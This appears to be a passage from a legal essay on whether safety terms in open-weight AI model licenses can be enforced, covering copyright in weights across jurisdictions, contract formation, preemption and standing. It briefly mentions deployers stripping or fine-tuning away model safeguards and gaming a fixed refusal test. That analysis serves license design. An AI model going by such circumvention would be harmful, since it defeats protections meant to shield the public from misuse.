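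This comparison is weak because a photographer's choices are visible in the photograph, while a developer can seldom say which creative decision any part of a weights file expresses. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that researchers can sometimes edit particular behaviors directly in the model, so a developer could claim more control over those edits than over the rest. But such edits affect only a small part of what a model does, and their purpose is usually functional as well.

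The developer might instead claim copyright in the training data as a compilation. US law protects a collection of unprotected items if someone selected or arranged them creatively. Downloading everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated filtering adds much creativity, though they say deliberate, individual decisions about what to include might count. A small dataset that experts assembled by hand would have a better chance. Even then, the copyright would extend to the model only if the developer showed that the weights are substantially similar to the dataset, which will rarely be true.

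A developer that relies on its training data to claim copyright in the weights also takes a risk, because US copyright does not extend to any part of a work that uses someone else's copyrighted material unlawfully. If the developer sued a deployer on this theory, it could have to defend the legality of its own training.

Developers can also stress that deployers copy the entire file, whereas many of the cases that denied protection to functional software involved competitors who copied only an interface so that their own programs would work with someone else's. But copying a whole work matters only if copyright protects it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher copied 1,309 listings from a rival's telephone directory and won in the Supreme Court because an alphabetical list of names and numbers was not original.

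The argument from function is weaker when applied to the whole file. Every computer program is functional, yet copyright protects programs because a programmer could have written the same program in many ways. Many different sets of weights could likewise produce a similar model, but no person chose among them. Authorship is therefore the harder obstacle for developers, and nobody has offered a convincing way around it for a large general-purpose model. A court could still decide that directing the training counts as authorship, particularly if the cost of the work impresses it, but *Feist* rejected effort as a basis for copyright.

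### Protected material in the same download

A licensor might get further by relying on copyright in the software that comes with the weights and runs the model. That software is probably protected, since programmers wrote it, but a deployer can easily do without it because many other programs can run the same weights. If a developer made its weights work only with its own software, others could write a compatible replacement. The Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which excused Google's copying of a programming interface, would help them.

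Henderson and Lemley also consider a plan in which a developer writes its own text, trains the model until it memorizes the text, and then argues that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US Copyright Act doesn't specify whether weights can be a copy of a work. At a minimum, the work would have to be fixed in the weights, which might be true if someone could reliably reproduce it from them.

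Large developers have a strong reason not to make this argument, because authors are using it against them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) summarizes two European rulings. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found that song lyrics were reproducibly contained in OpenAI's models, because simple prompts produced them. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that a model is not itself an "infringing copy" without proof that it stored copies of the works, which Getty did not have. Getty's appeal was pending in February 2026.

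These cases concern whether a model contains other people's works, not whether the developer has its own copyright in the model. The rights in memorized lyrics belong to the songwriter, not to OpenAI. If anything, the Munich decision creates a problem for licensors, because a developer cannot give deployers permission to copy lyrics it doesn't own.

A nonprofit that trained only on material it had permission to use would have less to lose from planting a text. But its copyright would cover only the text, and a deployer might be able to train it out of the model. A court might also see the plan as a trick. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer cartridges, a US appeals court said that copyright generally does not protect a sequence of code that others must include to make a compatible product.

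### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The same file can have different legal protection in different countries. Courts generally apply the copyright law of the place where the copying happened, so a French or Chinese developer that sued over a download in California would need a US copyright.

Developers would face familiar objections in the EU. The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains that weights are not written in a programming language, that no programmer controls their values, and that technical function dictates those values. The last objection seems the hardest to overcome, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original. Several European scholars have concluded that copyright does not cover weights.

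The EU also has a database right, which the US lacks. Under a 1996 directive, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years and doesn't require creativity. If it covered weights, it would bind people who had never agreed to a license. It could also extend to fine-tuned versions, as long as they still contained a substantial part of the original.

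Weights would first have to qualify as a database. The directive requires independent items that someone can access individually, and the Court of Justice has interpreted this generously. It accepted that a topographical map can be a database because pieces of information taken from it are still valuable to someone. The blog post argues that weights could qualify on the same reasoning. But a single weight is useless without the others, unlike the location of a single road, which a cyclist can use without the rest of the map.

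The investment must also be of the right kind. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), a bookmaker had copied lists of the horses running in each race. The Court of Justice held that only investment in obtaining existing material counts, not investment in creating new material. The Board had spent money deciding which horses would run, so that spending did not count. Training appears to create weights in much the same way. The blog post replies that the weights represent information that was already in the training data and that, being numbers, they existed before training anyway. But the horses also existed before the Board decided which would run, and the Court still treated the lists as new material. Training similarly adds the information that a number such as 0.1 belongs in a particular place in a particular layer.

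The post takes a more promising suggestion from the scholar Matthias Leistner, that systematically structuring raw data could count as an investment in presenting it. The post tentatively argues that weights are protected on this basis, and that this would give open-source license terms "some teeth". No court is known to have tested the idea on weights. Even if it succeeded, only companies and individuals based in the EU could own the right, so the French company Mistral might benefit but Meta and Moonshot would not.

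British law has an unusual rule that could help developers more. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a literary or artistic work that a computer generates without a human author can have copyright for 50 years. Its author is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it, a description that fits a company organizing a training run well. The company would still have to show that a file of weights is a literary work and that it is original. English courts now judge originality by asking whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it is unclear how a work with no human author could pass that test. The rule also may not last. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government proposed to abolish it unless there was enough evidence of its benefits.

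### China

Chinese law matters because Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of the leading open-weight models. China's courts have also been more willing than the US Copyright Office to recognize a human author of AI-generated work. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases, describes a dispute over a portrait of a woman that a man surnamed Li had made with Stable Diffusion. A blogger reused the портrait with Li's watermark cropped out. The court protected the picture as a work of art, finding that Li had made personal and aesthetic choices by selecting prompts, setting parameters and revising the result. It also confirmed that changing a prompt or parameter changed the picture.

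Li could see the picture and adjust it until it looked right. A developer could argue that it directs a training run in the same way, but nobody judges a weights file by its appearance. In *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, a Chinese law article on protecting model parameters, Liao (2026) concludes that weights fit copyright poorly. Liao argues that weights are not symbols that people use to express anything, and that developers' control over the data and training does not make them authors of the resulting numbers.

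The Chinese ruling closest to this question did not rest on copyright law. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced an effect that turned a user's face into a comic-book character in real time. Less than two months later, the company Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, claiming that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of its model. A Beijing trial court ruled for Douyin, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on March 31, 2025.

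China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) translates the Supreme People's Court's summary of the case. Douyin had invested heavily in its model, and the model's structure and parameters gave the company a competitive advantage. The judges thought it very likely that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly, because the two models were so alike, and Yiruike could not show that it had developed its own. They held that this use violated business ethics and therefore Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause against unfair conduct.

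National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the court protected the model "not under Copyright Law", but the Supreme People's Court's summary mentions no holding that copyright does not cover the weights. Liao criticizes the judges for not fully examining whether the intellectual property statutes applied. Liao also points out that some of the details they listed as parameters, such as the size of a filter, are design settings that engineers choose before training, not numbers that the model learned. The ruling is good evidence that Chinese law can protect a trained model from a copying competitor, but it leaves open whether copyright protects the weights.

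This claim would be of limited use to a licensor concerned about safety. Douyin had not invited anyone to take its model, whereas an open-weight developer invites everyone and objects only when someone breaks the license terms. The claim also depends on competition between the parties. Moonshot might succeed against a rival hosting company that ignored its license and took its customers. It would have a much weaker case against a hospital that used the model for a forbidden kind of diagnosis, because the hospital does not compete with Moonshot. Liao sees the same gap for academics, hobbyists and companies in unrelated industries, and proposes a new exclusive right in model parameters to fill it.

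### Why trade secrecy does not help

Developers of closed models can protect their weights as trade secrets. US and Chinese law both require that the information not be generally known and that its owner take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download no longer meets either requirement. A license term cannot restore the secrecy, because anyone can still download the weights.

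A developer that publishes its weights can still have trade secret protection for whatever it holds back. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, describes a case in which the Supreme People's Court protected a company's training code and labeled data in December 2025. In another case, a court protected a search algorithm built from publicly available models, because the company had tested thousands of combinations to find one that worked well and had not published the result. An open-weight developer could bring such a claim against an employee who leaked its training methods, but a deployer who only downloads the published weights does not take any of those secrets.

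Restricting access to approved users might keep model weights secret if there were few users and each promised confidentiality. Meta set looser restrictions for its first Llama model, which it offered to researchers who applied for access. Someone leaked the weights within a week. Liao doubts that weights released this way would have counted as secret even before the leak, because the release was open to an indefinite group of people.

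## Can a contract bind deployers if copyright does not?

A contract can restrict what someone does with a file that nobody owns, if that person agreed to it. The court held Zeidenberg to his promise about telephone listings even though it assumed that copyright did not cover them. State law governs most US contract claims, and Corley (2017), a federal magistrate judge, listed California's requirements in *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc.* The licensor must show that a contract exists, that the licensor kept its side, that the deployer broke the contract, and that the breach caused damage. For open weights, the contract's existence is usually the hardest to prove, because the deployer must have had notice of the terms, accepted them and received something in exchange.

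### Clicking "accept" and finding a license file

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), Netscape gave away a program for managing downloads. The web page mentioned a license only below the download button, where users had to scroll to see it. When some users sued over their privacy, Netscape invoked an arbitration clause in the license. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, applied California law and refused to enforce the clause, because clicking "download" did not show agreement to terms that a reasonable user would not have noticed.

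In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that users must get reasonably conspicuous notice of a website's terms and then do something that unambiguously shows acceptance. The websites failed this test because they mentioned their terms in small gray type near a large "continue" button and didn't say that pressing the button meant agreeing.

Henderson and Lemley, writing about AI companies, explain that US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must actively accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on the site. A notice near the sign-in button falls between the two. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion now require a click, so Deployer A would struggle to deny that it had a contract.

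A license file in a download folder is closer to Netscape's page. Unlike ProCD's software, a model runs whether or not the user has accepted its terms. Many programmers also download models with a script that never shows them a web page.

A company whose lawyers read the license file is in a weaker position, because US courts sometimes treat continued use as acceptance. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio looked up domain-name records on Register.com's system every day, and the terms appeared only after each answer. The Second Circuit upheld an injunction against Verio, which knew the terms and kept querying the system. In 2026, a federal judge found Anthropic bound by the user agreement of the discussion site Reddit, citing 100,000 alleged bot visits, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Both disputes concerned repeated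 visits to the plaintiff's own servers, whereas a deployer can download a model once from someone else's server and run it for years.

### Artifex and acceptance by conduct

*Artifex* is the most encouraging US case for a licensor whose terms nobody signed. The California company Artifex licenses its PDF interpreter, Ghostscript, either for a fee or free under the GPL. Hancom, a South Korean company, sold office software containing Ghostscript from 2008 to 2016 without paying the fee or supplying its own source code as the GPL required. A sales partner in South Korea tipped off Artifex, which sued for both copyright infringement and breach of contract.

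Hancom argued that it had never agreed to the GPL, but in April 2017 Corley let the contract claim proceed. The GPL states that anyone who modifies or distributes the program accepts the license by doing so, and Hancom had stated on its website that it used Ghostscript under the GPL.

The GPL's rule about acceptance works because only the license gives people permission to distribute the program, so a company that distributes it has either accepted the license or infringed copyright. If copyright does not cover model weights, Deployer B would not need anyone's permission to copy and share the model, so copying and sharing it would not show that Deployer B had accepted the license.

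Hancom's public statement is a more useful precedent for AI licensors. A company that displays "Built with Llama" because Meta's license requires it has partly admitted that it accepted the license. Attribution terms don't directly improve safety, but they could help a licensor prove that a contract exists.

A licensor must also show damage. Jacobsen, the model-train programmer, won his copyright appeal but then lost his contract claim back in the trial court. Loeb & Loeb's *Jacobsen v. Katzer et al* (2009) explains that he had alleged no specific harm from the breach. Artifex could point to the license fee that Hancom had avoided, and Corley's second order in *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc* (2017) held that a jury could use that fee to value the breach. A developer that gives its model to everyone for free has no such fee, and the victim of a misused model is usually someone other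 than the developer. This is one reason to set a sum for damages in the license, although courts may treat that sum as a penalty.

The court in *Artifex* never issued a final ruling on any of this. As *What legal remedies exist for breach of GPL software?* notes, Hancom conceded at the next stage that a contract existed, and the companies settled privately.

### Following the license down the chain

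In the hypothetical, Deployer A clicks "accept" on the developer's page and receives a download from the licensor's server, which the licensor was free to withhold. That is probably enough of an exchange for a contract, even if copyright does not protect the weights and the download is free. Corley took a similar view of the GPL, reasoning that Artifex gave its program away in return for users making their own software open source.

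Deployer B didn't click anything at the mirror site, so it never agreed to the license. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, there was no exchange either, because B got the file from the mirror and didn't need the licensor's permission to use it. Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, made a related argument when the social media platform X sued it, contending that posted terms involved neither real assent nor a bargain, according to Courthouse News' *Judge tosses X's contract claims against data scraping company*.

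The licensor could instead sue the mirror's operator, if the operator had accepted the license and then shared the model without its terms. Such lawsuits might discourage established hosting sites from dropping licenses. But the operator may be a hobbyist with no money, and winning the case would not bind the people who had already downloaded the model.

Deployer C received a modified version. If the person who modified it dropped the restrictions, C never agreed to them. If that person made C accept the same terms, C made a promise to the modifier, and the original licensor may not be able to enforce it. An automatic license from the original licensor, like the GPL's, would not solve this, because it would only give C permission, and C must agree to a promise to be bound by it. The licensor might instead claim to be a third-party beneficiary, someone the contract was meant to benefit. *Software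 Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* tests that theory for the GPL in California.

Users of a hosted service have even less connection to the license. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that people who download a model with its license may have obligations under it. People who only send requests to a hosted model, or collect its published outputs, may never have seen the license and so never agreed to it.

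Even so, a licensor doesn't need a contract with each customer if it signs a separate agreement with the host, as Moonshot requires of larger hosts. The host can promise to impose the safety terms on its customers and accept liability if it doesn't.

In many US states, people who never agreed to a contract can also be liable for interfering with it if they know about it and deliberately cause someone else to break it. Alsup (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed X to bring such a claim in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, because Bright Data allegedly sold tools that led its customers to violate X's terms. A business that strips the safeguards from Llama models for paying customers might face a similar claim if those customers had accepted Meta's license. However, X alleged overloaded servers and lost fees, whereas a licensor of free weights would again have trouble showing damage.

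### When federal copyright law overrides the contract

Even Deployer A, which clicked "accept", could raise preemption as a defense. Congress decided what copyright owners may control and what stays free for everyone. If states enforced any contract that restricted copying, a company could use its terms of service to restore protection that Congress had withheld. A US court may therefore have to answer three questions.

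1. Does the claim concern the kind of material that copyright law deals with?
2. If so, does the claim enforce a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution?
3. Even if it doesn't, would enforcing the contract obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act?

Answering yes to both of the first two questions leads to "express" preemption under section 301 of the Act, while answering yes to the third leads to "conflict" preemption.

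A licensor can't safely avoid copyright preemption by conceding that nobody owns the weights. Several appeals courts have held that preemption extends to material that copyright does not protect, such as facts and ideas in a written work. X made a similar argument about unprotected data such as lists of followers, and Judge Alsup rejected it. The Eleventh Circuit, however, held in 2004 that copyright law did not preempt a claim over stolen ideas, because ideas fall outside the subject matter of copyright. A licensor could argue the same about weights, but Henderson and Lemley consider that decision an outlier that conflicts with the statute.

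US courts disagree most about the second question. They look for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove that makes the claim different in kind from copyright infringement. *ProCD* found that element in the agreement itself, reasoning that an ordinary two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright. On this view, preemption almost never defeats a contract claim.

The Second Circuit took a narrower view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics that its users transcribe, and its terms forbade copying them. It accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms instead of infringement. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to enforce a promise not to copy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

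The Second Circuit therefore considers what the deployer promised, whereas the court in *ProCD* considered only whether there was a promise. Courts in New York and Chicago could rule differently on the same license. Henderson and Lemley write that the Sixth Circuit sides with the Second and that the law in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is uncertain.

### X Corp. v. Bright Data and what came after

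The third question received little attention until May 2024, when Alsup dismissed X's first set of claims. X's users own their posts and had given X only a nonexclusive license to them. Alsup held that X could not use its terms to stop others from copying the posts, because doing so would interfere with the users' own rights, eliminate fair use (the US rule that permits some unauthorized copying) and restrict access to facts that Congress had left free to use. He distinguished a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies from standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

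Law professor Guy Rub welcomed the decision in a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. He thinks judges should ask whether a contract undermines copyright policy instead of searching for an extra element. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) suggests that X's lack of exclusive rights may limit the ruling. A model developer differs from X because no user or other outside author owns the weights. But if copyright leaves the weights free for everyone to use, Alsup's concern about locking up public material applies directly to them.

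In November 2024, Alsup let X revive its claims over access, because X now alleged that Bright Data had used fake accounts to get past X's limits and had burdened its servers. X's claims over copying and selling the data remained preempted. A developer could make a similar access claim against someone who lied to get past a download page. But once the weights are on the deployer's machine, running them no longer involves access to the developer's system.

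Another judge in the same district was more receptive to a contract claim in March 2026. Reddit had sued Anthropic in a California state court for scraping its site, and Anthropic had moved the case to federal court. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*, Thompson found that a claim based on a ban on scraping for commercial use was different in kind from a copyright claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026) adds that she relied on the agreement's limits on methods of access.

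The ruling helps licensors somewhat, because it treats a limit on the purpose of copying as more than a limit on copying itself. But neither district judge's decision binds other courts, and Thompson's ruling decided only which court should hear the case. Reddit and Anthropic argued about preemption again before a San Francisco state judge in August 2026 (*Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, Daily Journal, 2026).

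European law takes a different approach. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had ticked a box accepting Ryanair's ban on commercial data collection. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive's limits on contract terms don't apply to a database that the directive doesn't protect, so the database's operator may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. If European courts treated model weights similarly, the lack of an intellectual property right in them would not prevent a licensor from enforcing a contract against someone who had accepted it.

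### Which duties are more than a ban on copying?

No known US decision applies preemption to a license for model weights. The table estimates how each duty in the hypothetical license would fare in a court that examines the content of the promise, as the Second Circuit does.

| Duty | What the deployer promises | Risk of express preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | To send information to someone | Low, because copyright imposes no such duty |
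| Avoid forbidden uses | Not to use the model for certain purposes | Fairly low for fraud or harassment, higher for a ban on training competing models |
| Keep the safeguards | To run certain protections and not to train them away | Low for running a filter, higher for a ban on modifying the weights |
| Pass on the terms | To attach conditions when distributing the model | Uncertain |
| Pay $1 million per breach | To pay a foundation after breaking another term | Probably depends on which term the deployer broke |

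The duty to pass on the terms is hard to classify because it governs distribution, which copyright also controls, but requires the deployer to do something extra. In *Artifex*, Corley faced the same problem with the GPL. Artifex cited *Versata v. Ameriprise*, in which a Texas federal court had held that the promise to release source code was an extra element. Hancom cited the trial court's later ruling in *Jacobsen*, which held that copyright law preempted a contract claim. Corley sided with Artifex, noting that Hancom had the burden of proving preemption and had not explained why the source-code duty was not an extra element. Corley added that copyright law does not preempt claims about copying done entirely abroad.

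A promise to pay usually helps a contract claim survive preemption, even in strict courts, because copyright law contains no such promise. But the cases Henderson and Lemley cite concern payment for using something, while the hypothetical license charges nothing for use and demands money only after a breach. A court could reasonably base its preemption analysis on the term the deployer broke rather than on the payment.

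The duty to report incidents has the best chance of surviving preemption, though copyright would give it almost no support. Copyright would give much more support to a ban on redistributing modified models, but that ban is the term most likely to be preempted as a matter of contract. A licensor therefore can't assume that contract law will enforce the terms that copyright fails to protect.

### Is contract law a mirage?

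Henderson and Lemley argue that open-source licenses work because the copyright owner can withdraw permission to use the work from anyone who ignores the terms. Without copyright in the weights, an AI developer has no permission to withdraw. It can rely only on the promises of people who accepted its license, and that license encourages them to pass the model on to people who have made no such promises.

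Henderson and Lemley dispute the argument that a developer's restrictions should bind each new holder of the file, as some restrictions on land bind each new owner. They say that US courts dislike such restrictions on things the claimant does not own, and that the cases allowing them generally involve terms attached to a particular object or piece of software. They also doubt that developers will sue even when they have a good claim. Many developers collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it, so winning against a deployer could strengthen the contract claims against the developers themselves.

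Terms that suppress competition are the most vulnerable. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a US appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the license barred customers from making competing products for 99 years. The Viral License proposal's ban on competing with a safety-conscious project has a better purpose than Lasercomb's, but it would still invite an antitrust challenge.

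The best answer to Henderson and Lemley starts from their own analysis of safety terms. They think a ban on impersonating real people or writing malware may well survive preemption, because it protects interests other than control over copying. They also expect the public benefits of such terms to influence judges. The Reddit ruling, which came after their article, gives a licensor another argument. A foundation that trains no models would also not need to worry about strengthening contract claims against its own data collection.

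The foundation would have to be careful about accepting money, however. X told Alsup that its terms protected users' privacy, but he observed that X was "happy to allow" the copying "so long as it gets paid". Henderson and Lemley likewise expect courts to be less sympathetic to safety terms that disguise commercial ones. A foundation that forgave dangerous uses in return for $1 million would have trouble convincing a judge that it was protecting the public.

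This answer works well for Deployer A, and for hosts and large companies that sign negotiated agreements, but not for anyone who prefers to avoid the contract. If copyright does not protect the weights, a company that dislikes the terms can download the same file from a mirror instead. Contract law would then mostly bind deployers who want a good relationship with the developer, and many of them would probably have behaved well anyway.

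### What would "adequate" safeguards mean in court?

Even a deployer that accepted the license can dispute what it promised. Kate Downing, an open-source licensing lawyer, has criticized Responsible AI Licenses for use restrictions too vague to apply reliably. The same criticism applies to a promise to keep "adequate" safeguards.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical records. The original model refused 97% of the dangerous requests in a test, and the new version refuses 91%. The hospital adds a filter that catches some of the rest. The foundation says these safeguards are inadequate, and the hospital says they are normal for its field.

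A US court would not necessarily throw out the clause. Judges often apply words like "reasonable", and a contract term is generally definite enough if a court can tell whether someone broke it and what the remedy should be. The judge or jury would hear about the purpose of the license, published guidance and the practices of similar hospitals. Experts would disagree about whether the safeguards had to stop a careless employee or a determined attacker. If both readings remained plausible, the court might choose the hospital's, because US courts often interpret an ambiguous standard form against whoever wrote it.

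The foundation would have even more trouble getting an order requiring the hospital to improve its safeguards. Corley discussed a California case in which the court dismissed a request for this kind of order because the agreement did not make the required act "clearly ascertainable". An order to make safeguards "adequate" would have the same problem, because the hospital would not know when it had complied.

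A licensor could replace the vague clause with a test. The numbers below are only illustrative.

> **Vague:** The deployer shall maintain adequate safeguards against harmful use.

> **Measurable:** Before offering a modified version to anyone outside its staff, the deployer shall test that version on the 1,000 prompts in Test Set 3 under the settings in Schedule A. The deployer may offer the version only if the version refuses at least 98% of the prompts that the original model refused. The deployer shall keep the full results for three years and send them to the licensor within 14 days of a request.

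The hospital can now check before launch whether it complies, and a judge can decide by counting refusals. The fixed settings matter because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The test would also catch many companies that weakened the safeguards by accident, which a ban on "intentional" removal would miss. The separate promise to keep and send the results has little to do with copying, so it should be relatively safe from preemption.

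The measurable clause is easier to enforce but easier to game. A deployer could train its model to refuse those 1,000 prompts and little else. Keeping the prompts secret would make this harder, but then honest deployers couldn't check whether their own models comply. The test also doesn't measure what people do with the model, and this version of the clause exempts internal use.

A fixed test will also become outdated. The license could let the licensor replace it, but a deployer that never returns to the download page may not hear about the change. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that the company had merely posted on its website. The licensor would need to notify each deployer. It could reach the hospital if the hospital had an account, but not someone who got the model from a mirror.

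## Who is entitled to sue?

Before a court considers whether a deployer broke a license, the plaintiff must have standing, the legal right to bring the claim. A regulator gets standing from a statute. A foundation that neither made nor supplied the model starts without it, and the ways to get it differ between copyright and contract.

### Copyright owners and exclusive licensees

Under section 501(b) of the US Copyright Act, only the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right" may sue for infringement, and only over infringements that happen while it owns that right. An owner can transfer the exclusive rights separately, and US law treats an exclusive licensee as the owner of whichever right it holds. Ordinary deployers have nonexclusive licenses, so they can't sue for infringement.

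The easiest arrangement for an AI developer would be to keep its copyright and sign over only the right to sue. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005). Nancey Silvers had written a television film called *The Other Woman* for a production company, which owned the copyright. When Sony released *Stepmom*, which Silvers considered too similar, the company assigned her its claims against Sony but kept the copyright. A divided eleven-judge panel held that she could not sue, because Congress had allowed only the owner of an exclusive right under copyright to sue for infringement, and the right to sue is not itself one of those rights. The same rule would bar a foundation that had no part in making a model, since it barred even the writer of the script.

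Righthaven, a Nevada company, tried to get around this rule. From 2010 it brought more than 200 lawsuits against bloggers and website owners who had reposted newspaper articles, most of them from the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*. On paper, the newspaper's publisher had assigned Righthaven the copyright in each article. But a separate agreement left the publisher with the exclusive right to use the articles and let it take the copyrights back. Righthaven could only sue and share the proceeds.

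In *Righthaven v. Hoehn* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that Righthaven was not a copyright owner, even though its contract called it one. Righthaven rewrote the agreement after filing its lawsuits, but that was too late because standing depends on the facts at the time of filing.

An AI foundation could easily make the same mistake, since the developer wants to keep running its business and the foundation only wants to enforce the license. One of two safer arrangements is for the developer to assign the whole copyright in a signed document and take back a nonexclusive license for its own use. The foundation would then be the true owner, but the developer would need its consent to sell anyone exclusive rights. A company like Moonshot, which makes money by negotiating with hosts, would probably refuse.

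Alternatively, the foundation could become the exclusive licensor of the open-weight version. In *Minden Pictures v. John Wiley* (2015), photographers had kept their copyrights but made an agency their exclusive agent for licensing the pictures. The Ninth Circuit let the agency sue a publisher that had allegedly exceeded its licenses. Two years later, in *DRK Photo v. McGraw-Hill*, the same court did not let an agency sue because its arrangement was nonexclusive. A foundation that issues the licenses itself is therefore much more likely to be allowed to sue than one that is brought in only for litigation.

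The foundation's rights would also have to match the breach. An exclusive right to distribute the weights would support a claim against the operator of a mirror site, but not against a company that strips out the safeguards for its own use, which would require the right to adapt the model. The arrangement fails if copyright doesn't cover the weights, because the developer then has no copyright to transfer.

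UK law is somewhat more flexible. Under section 101A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, even a nonexclusive licensee can sue if the owner's signed license expressly allows it and the infringement is directly connected to something the licensee did under the license. If the copyright in a model is valid, a foundation that distributed the model with the developer's permission might be able to use this rule against people who misused the copies it had supplied.

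### Contract claims are easier to hand over

The rule in *Silvers* comes from the Copyright Act and doesn't apply to contracts. US states generally allow people to assign a breach of contract claim to someone else, and federal courts let the new holder sue even with no money of their own at stake. In *Sprint v. APCC* (2008), payphone operators had assigned their claims for unpaid fees to collection firms, which promised to hand over whatever they recovered. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let the firms sue.

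A developer could assign its claim against Deployer A, which clicked "accept", in the same way. But the foundation would get only the claim the developer had, so it would face the same difficulty in showing that misuse of a free model caused the developer any loss. The developer would also have to be willing to assign the claim.

A foundation would be more independent if the license itself gave it rights. It could then sue as a third-party beneficiary. The leading California case on such claims is *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). An employee of a travel company said she had been underpaid and sued the company's payroll provider, ADP, for breaking its contract with her employer. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) quotes the California Supreme Court's test. The outsider must show that:

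1. it would in fact benefit from the contract;
2. providing that benefit was "a motivating purpose" of the contracting parties;
3. letting it enforce the contract fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

The employee's claim failed because her employer had hired ADP to help it run its payroll, and the benefit to employees from correct paychecks was not enough to let her sue. The court also doubted that an employer would want its workers to sue the payroll provider, since the provider would pass on its legal costs and the workers could already sue the employer.

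### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

A California court is now applying this test to the GPL in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. The plaintiff, the Software Freedom Conservancy, is a nonprofit that supports free-software projects. Starting in 2018, it bought several Vizio smart televisions that ran Linux and other programs under version 2 of the GPL and a related license. Both licenses require the manufacturer to provide the source code or offer to provide it.

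Vizio did make an offer, but PPC Land reports that the Conservancy complained it was several menus deep and that people could find it only after connecting the television to the internet and accepting Vizio's data-collection terms. According to heise online's *TV Software*, Vizio repeatedly sent the Conservancy code that was incomplete or would not compile.

On October 19, 2021, the Conservancy sued Vizio in Orange County Superior Court in California. Copyright holders had brought all earlier US cases over the GPL, but the Conservancy sued as a buyer of televisions. It argued that Vizio had accepted a contract with the programmers, and that this contract was meant to benefit people who receive the software. The complaint asks for the source code, and Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* stresses that it demands no financial compensation.

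Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. If that argument had succeeded, the Conservancy would have needed to own a copyright to continue. In May 2022, a federal judge held that copyright law did not preempt the claim and sent the case back to state court.

Vizio then asked the state judge, Sandy Leal, to end the case without a trial, and she refused on December 29, 2023. She agreed that the claim was not preempted and turned to the third part of the *Goonewardene* test, the only part Vizio disputed. As DLA Piper explains, she relied on the GPL's wording, which requires distributors to make sure that recipients can get the source code. Vizio argued that the copyright holders could enforce this duty themselves. Leal replied that they had no economic reason to, because they "would bear all the enforcement costs with no real benefit themselves".

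That reasoning would help an AI foundation, because a developer that gives its model away has equally little to gain from suing. But Leal had decided only that the Conservancy's claim could go to trial. Leal's later decisions show that heise online goes too far in treating the 2023 rulings as having established that buyers can enforce the GPL.

In March 2024, Judge Leal denied a motion by the Conservancy because it covered only one of the ways the GPL lets a company provide source code. The Conservancy tried again, and on the morning of December 4, 2025, Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio did owe the Conservancy the code for the television the Conservancy had bought (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*, 2025). A tentative ruling only shows which way a judge is leaning before the lawyers argue, and this one did not last.

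On December 23, 2025, Leal decided a separate motion in Vizio's favor. Her Orange County Superior Court order in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025) holds that Vizio doesn't have to let people reinstall the software on its televisions and keep the televisions working. Vizio only has to make the code available so that "Plaintiff or other third parties" can obtain it and change it for use elsewhere.

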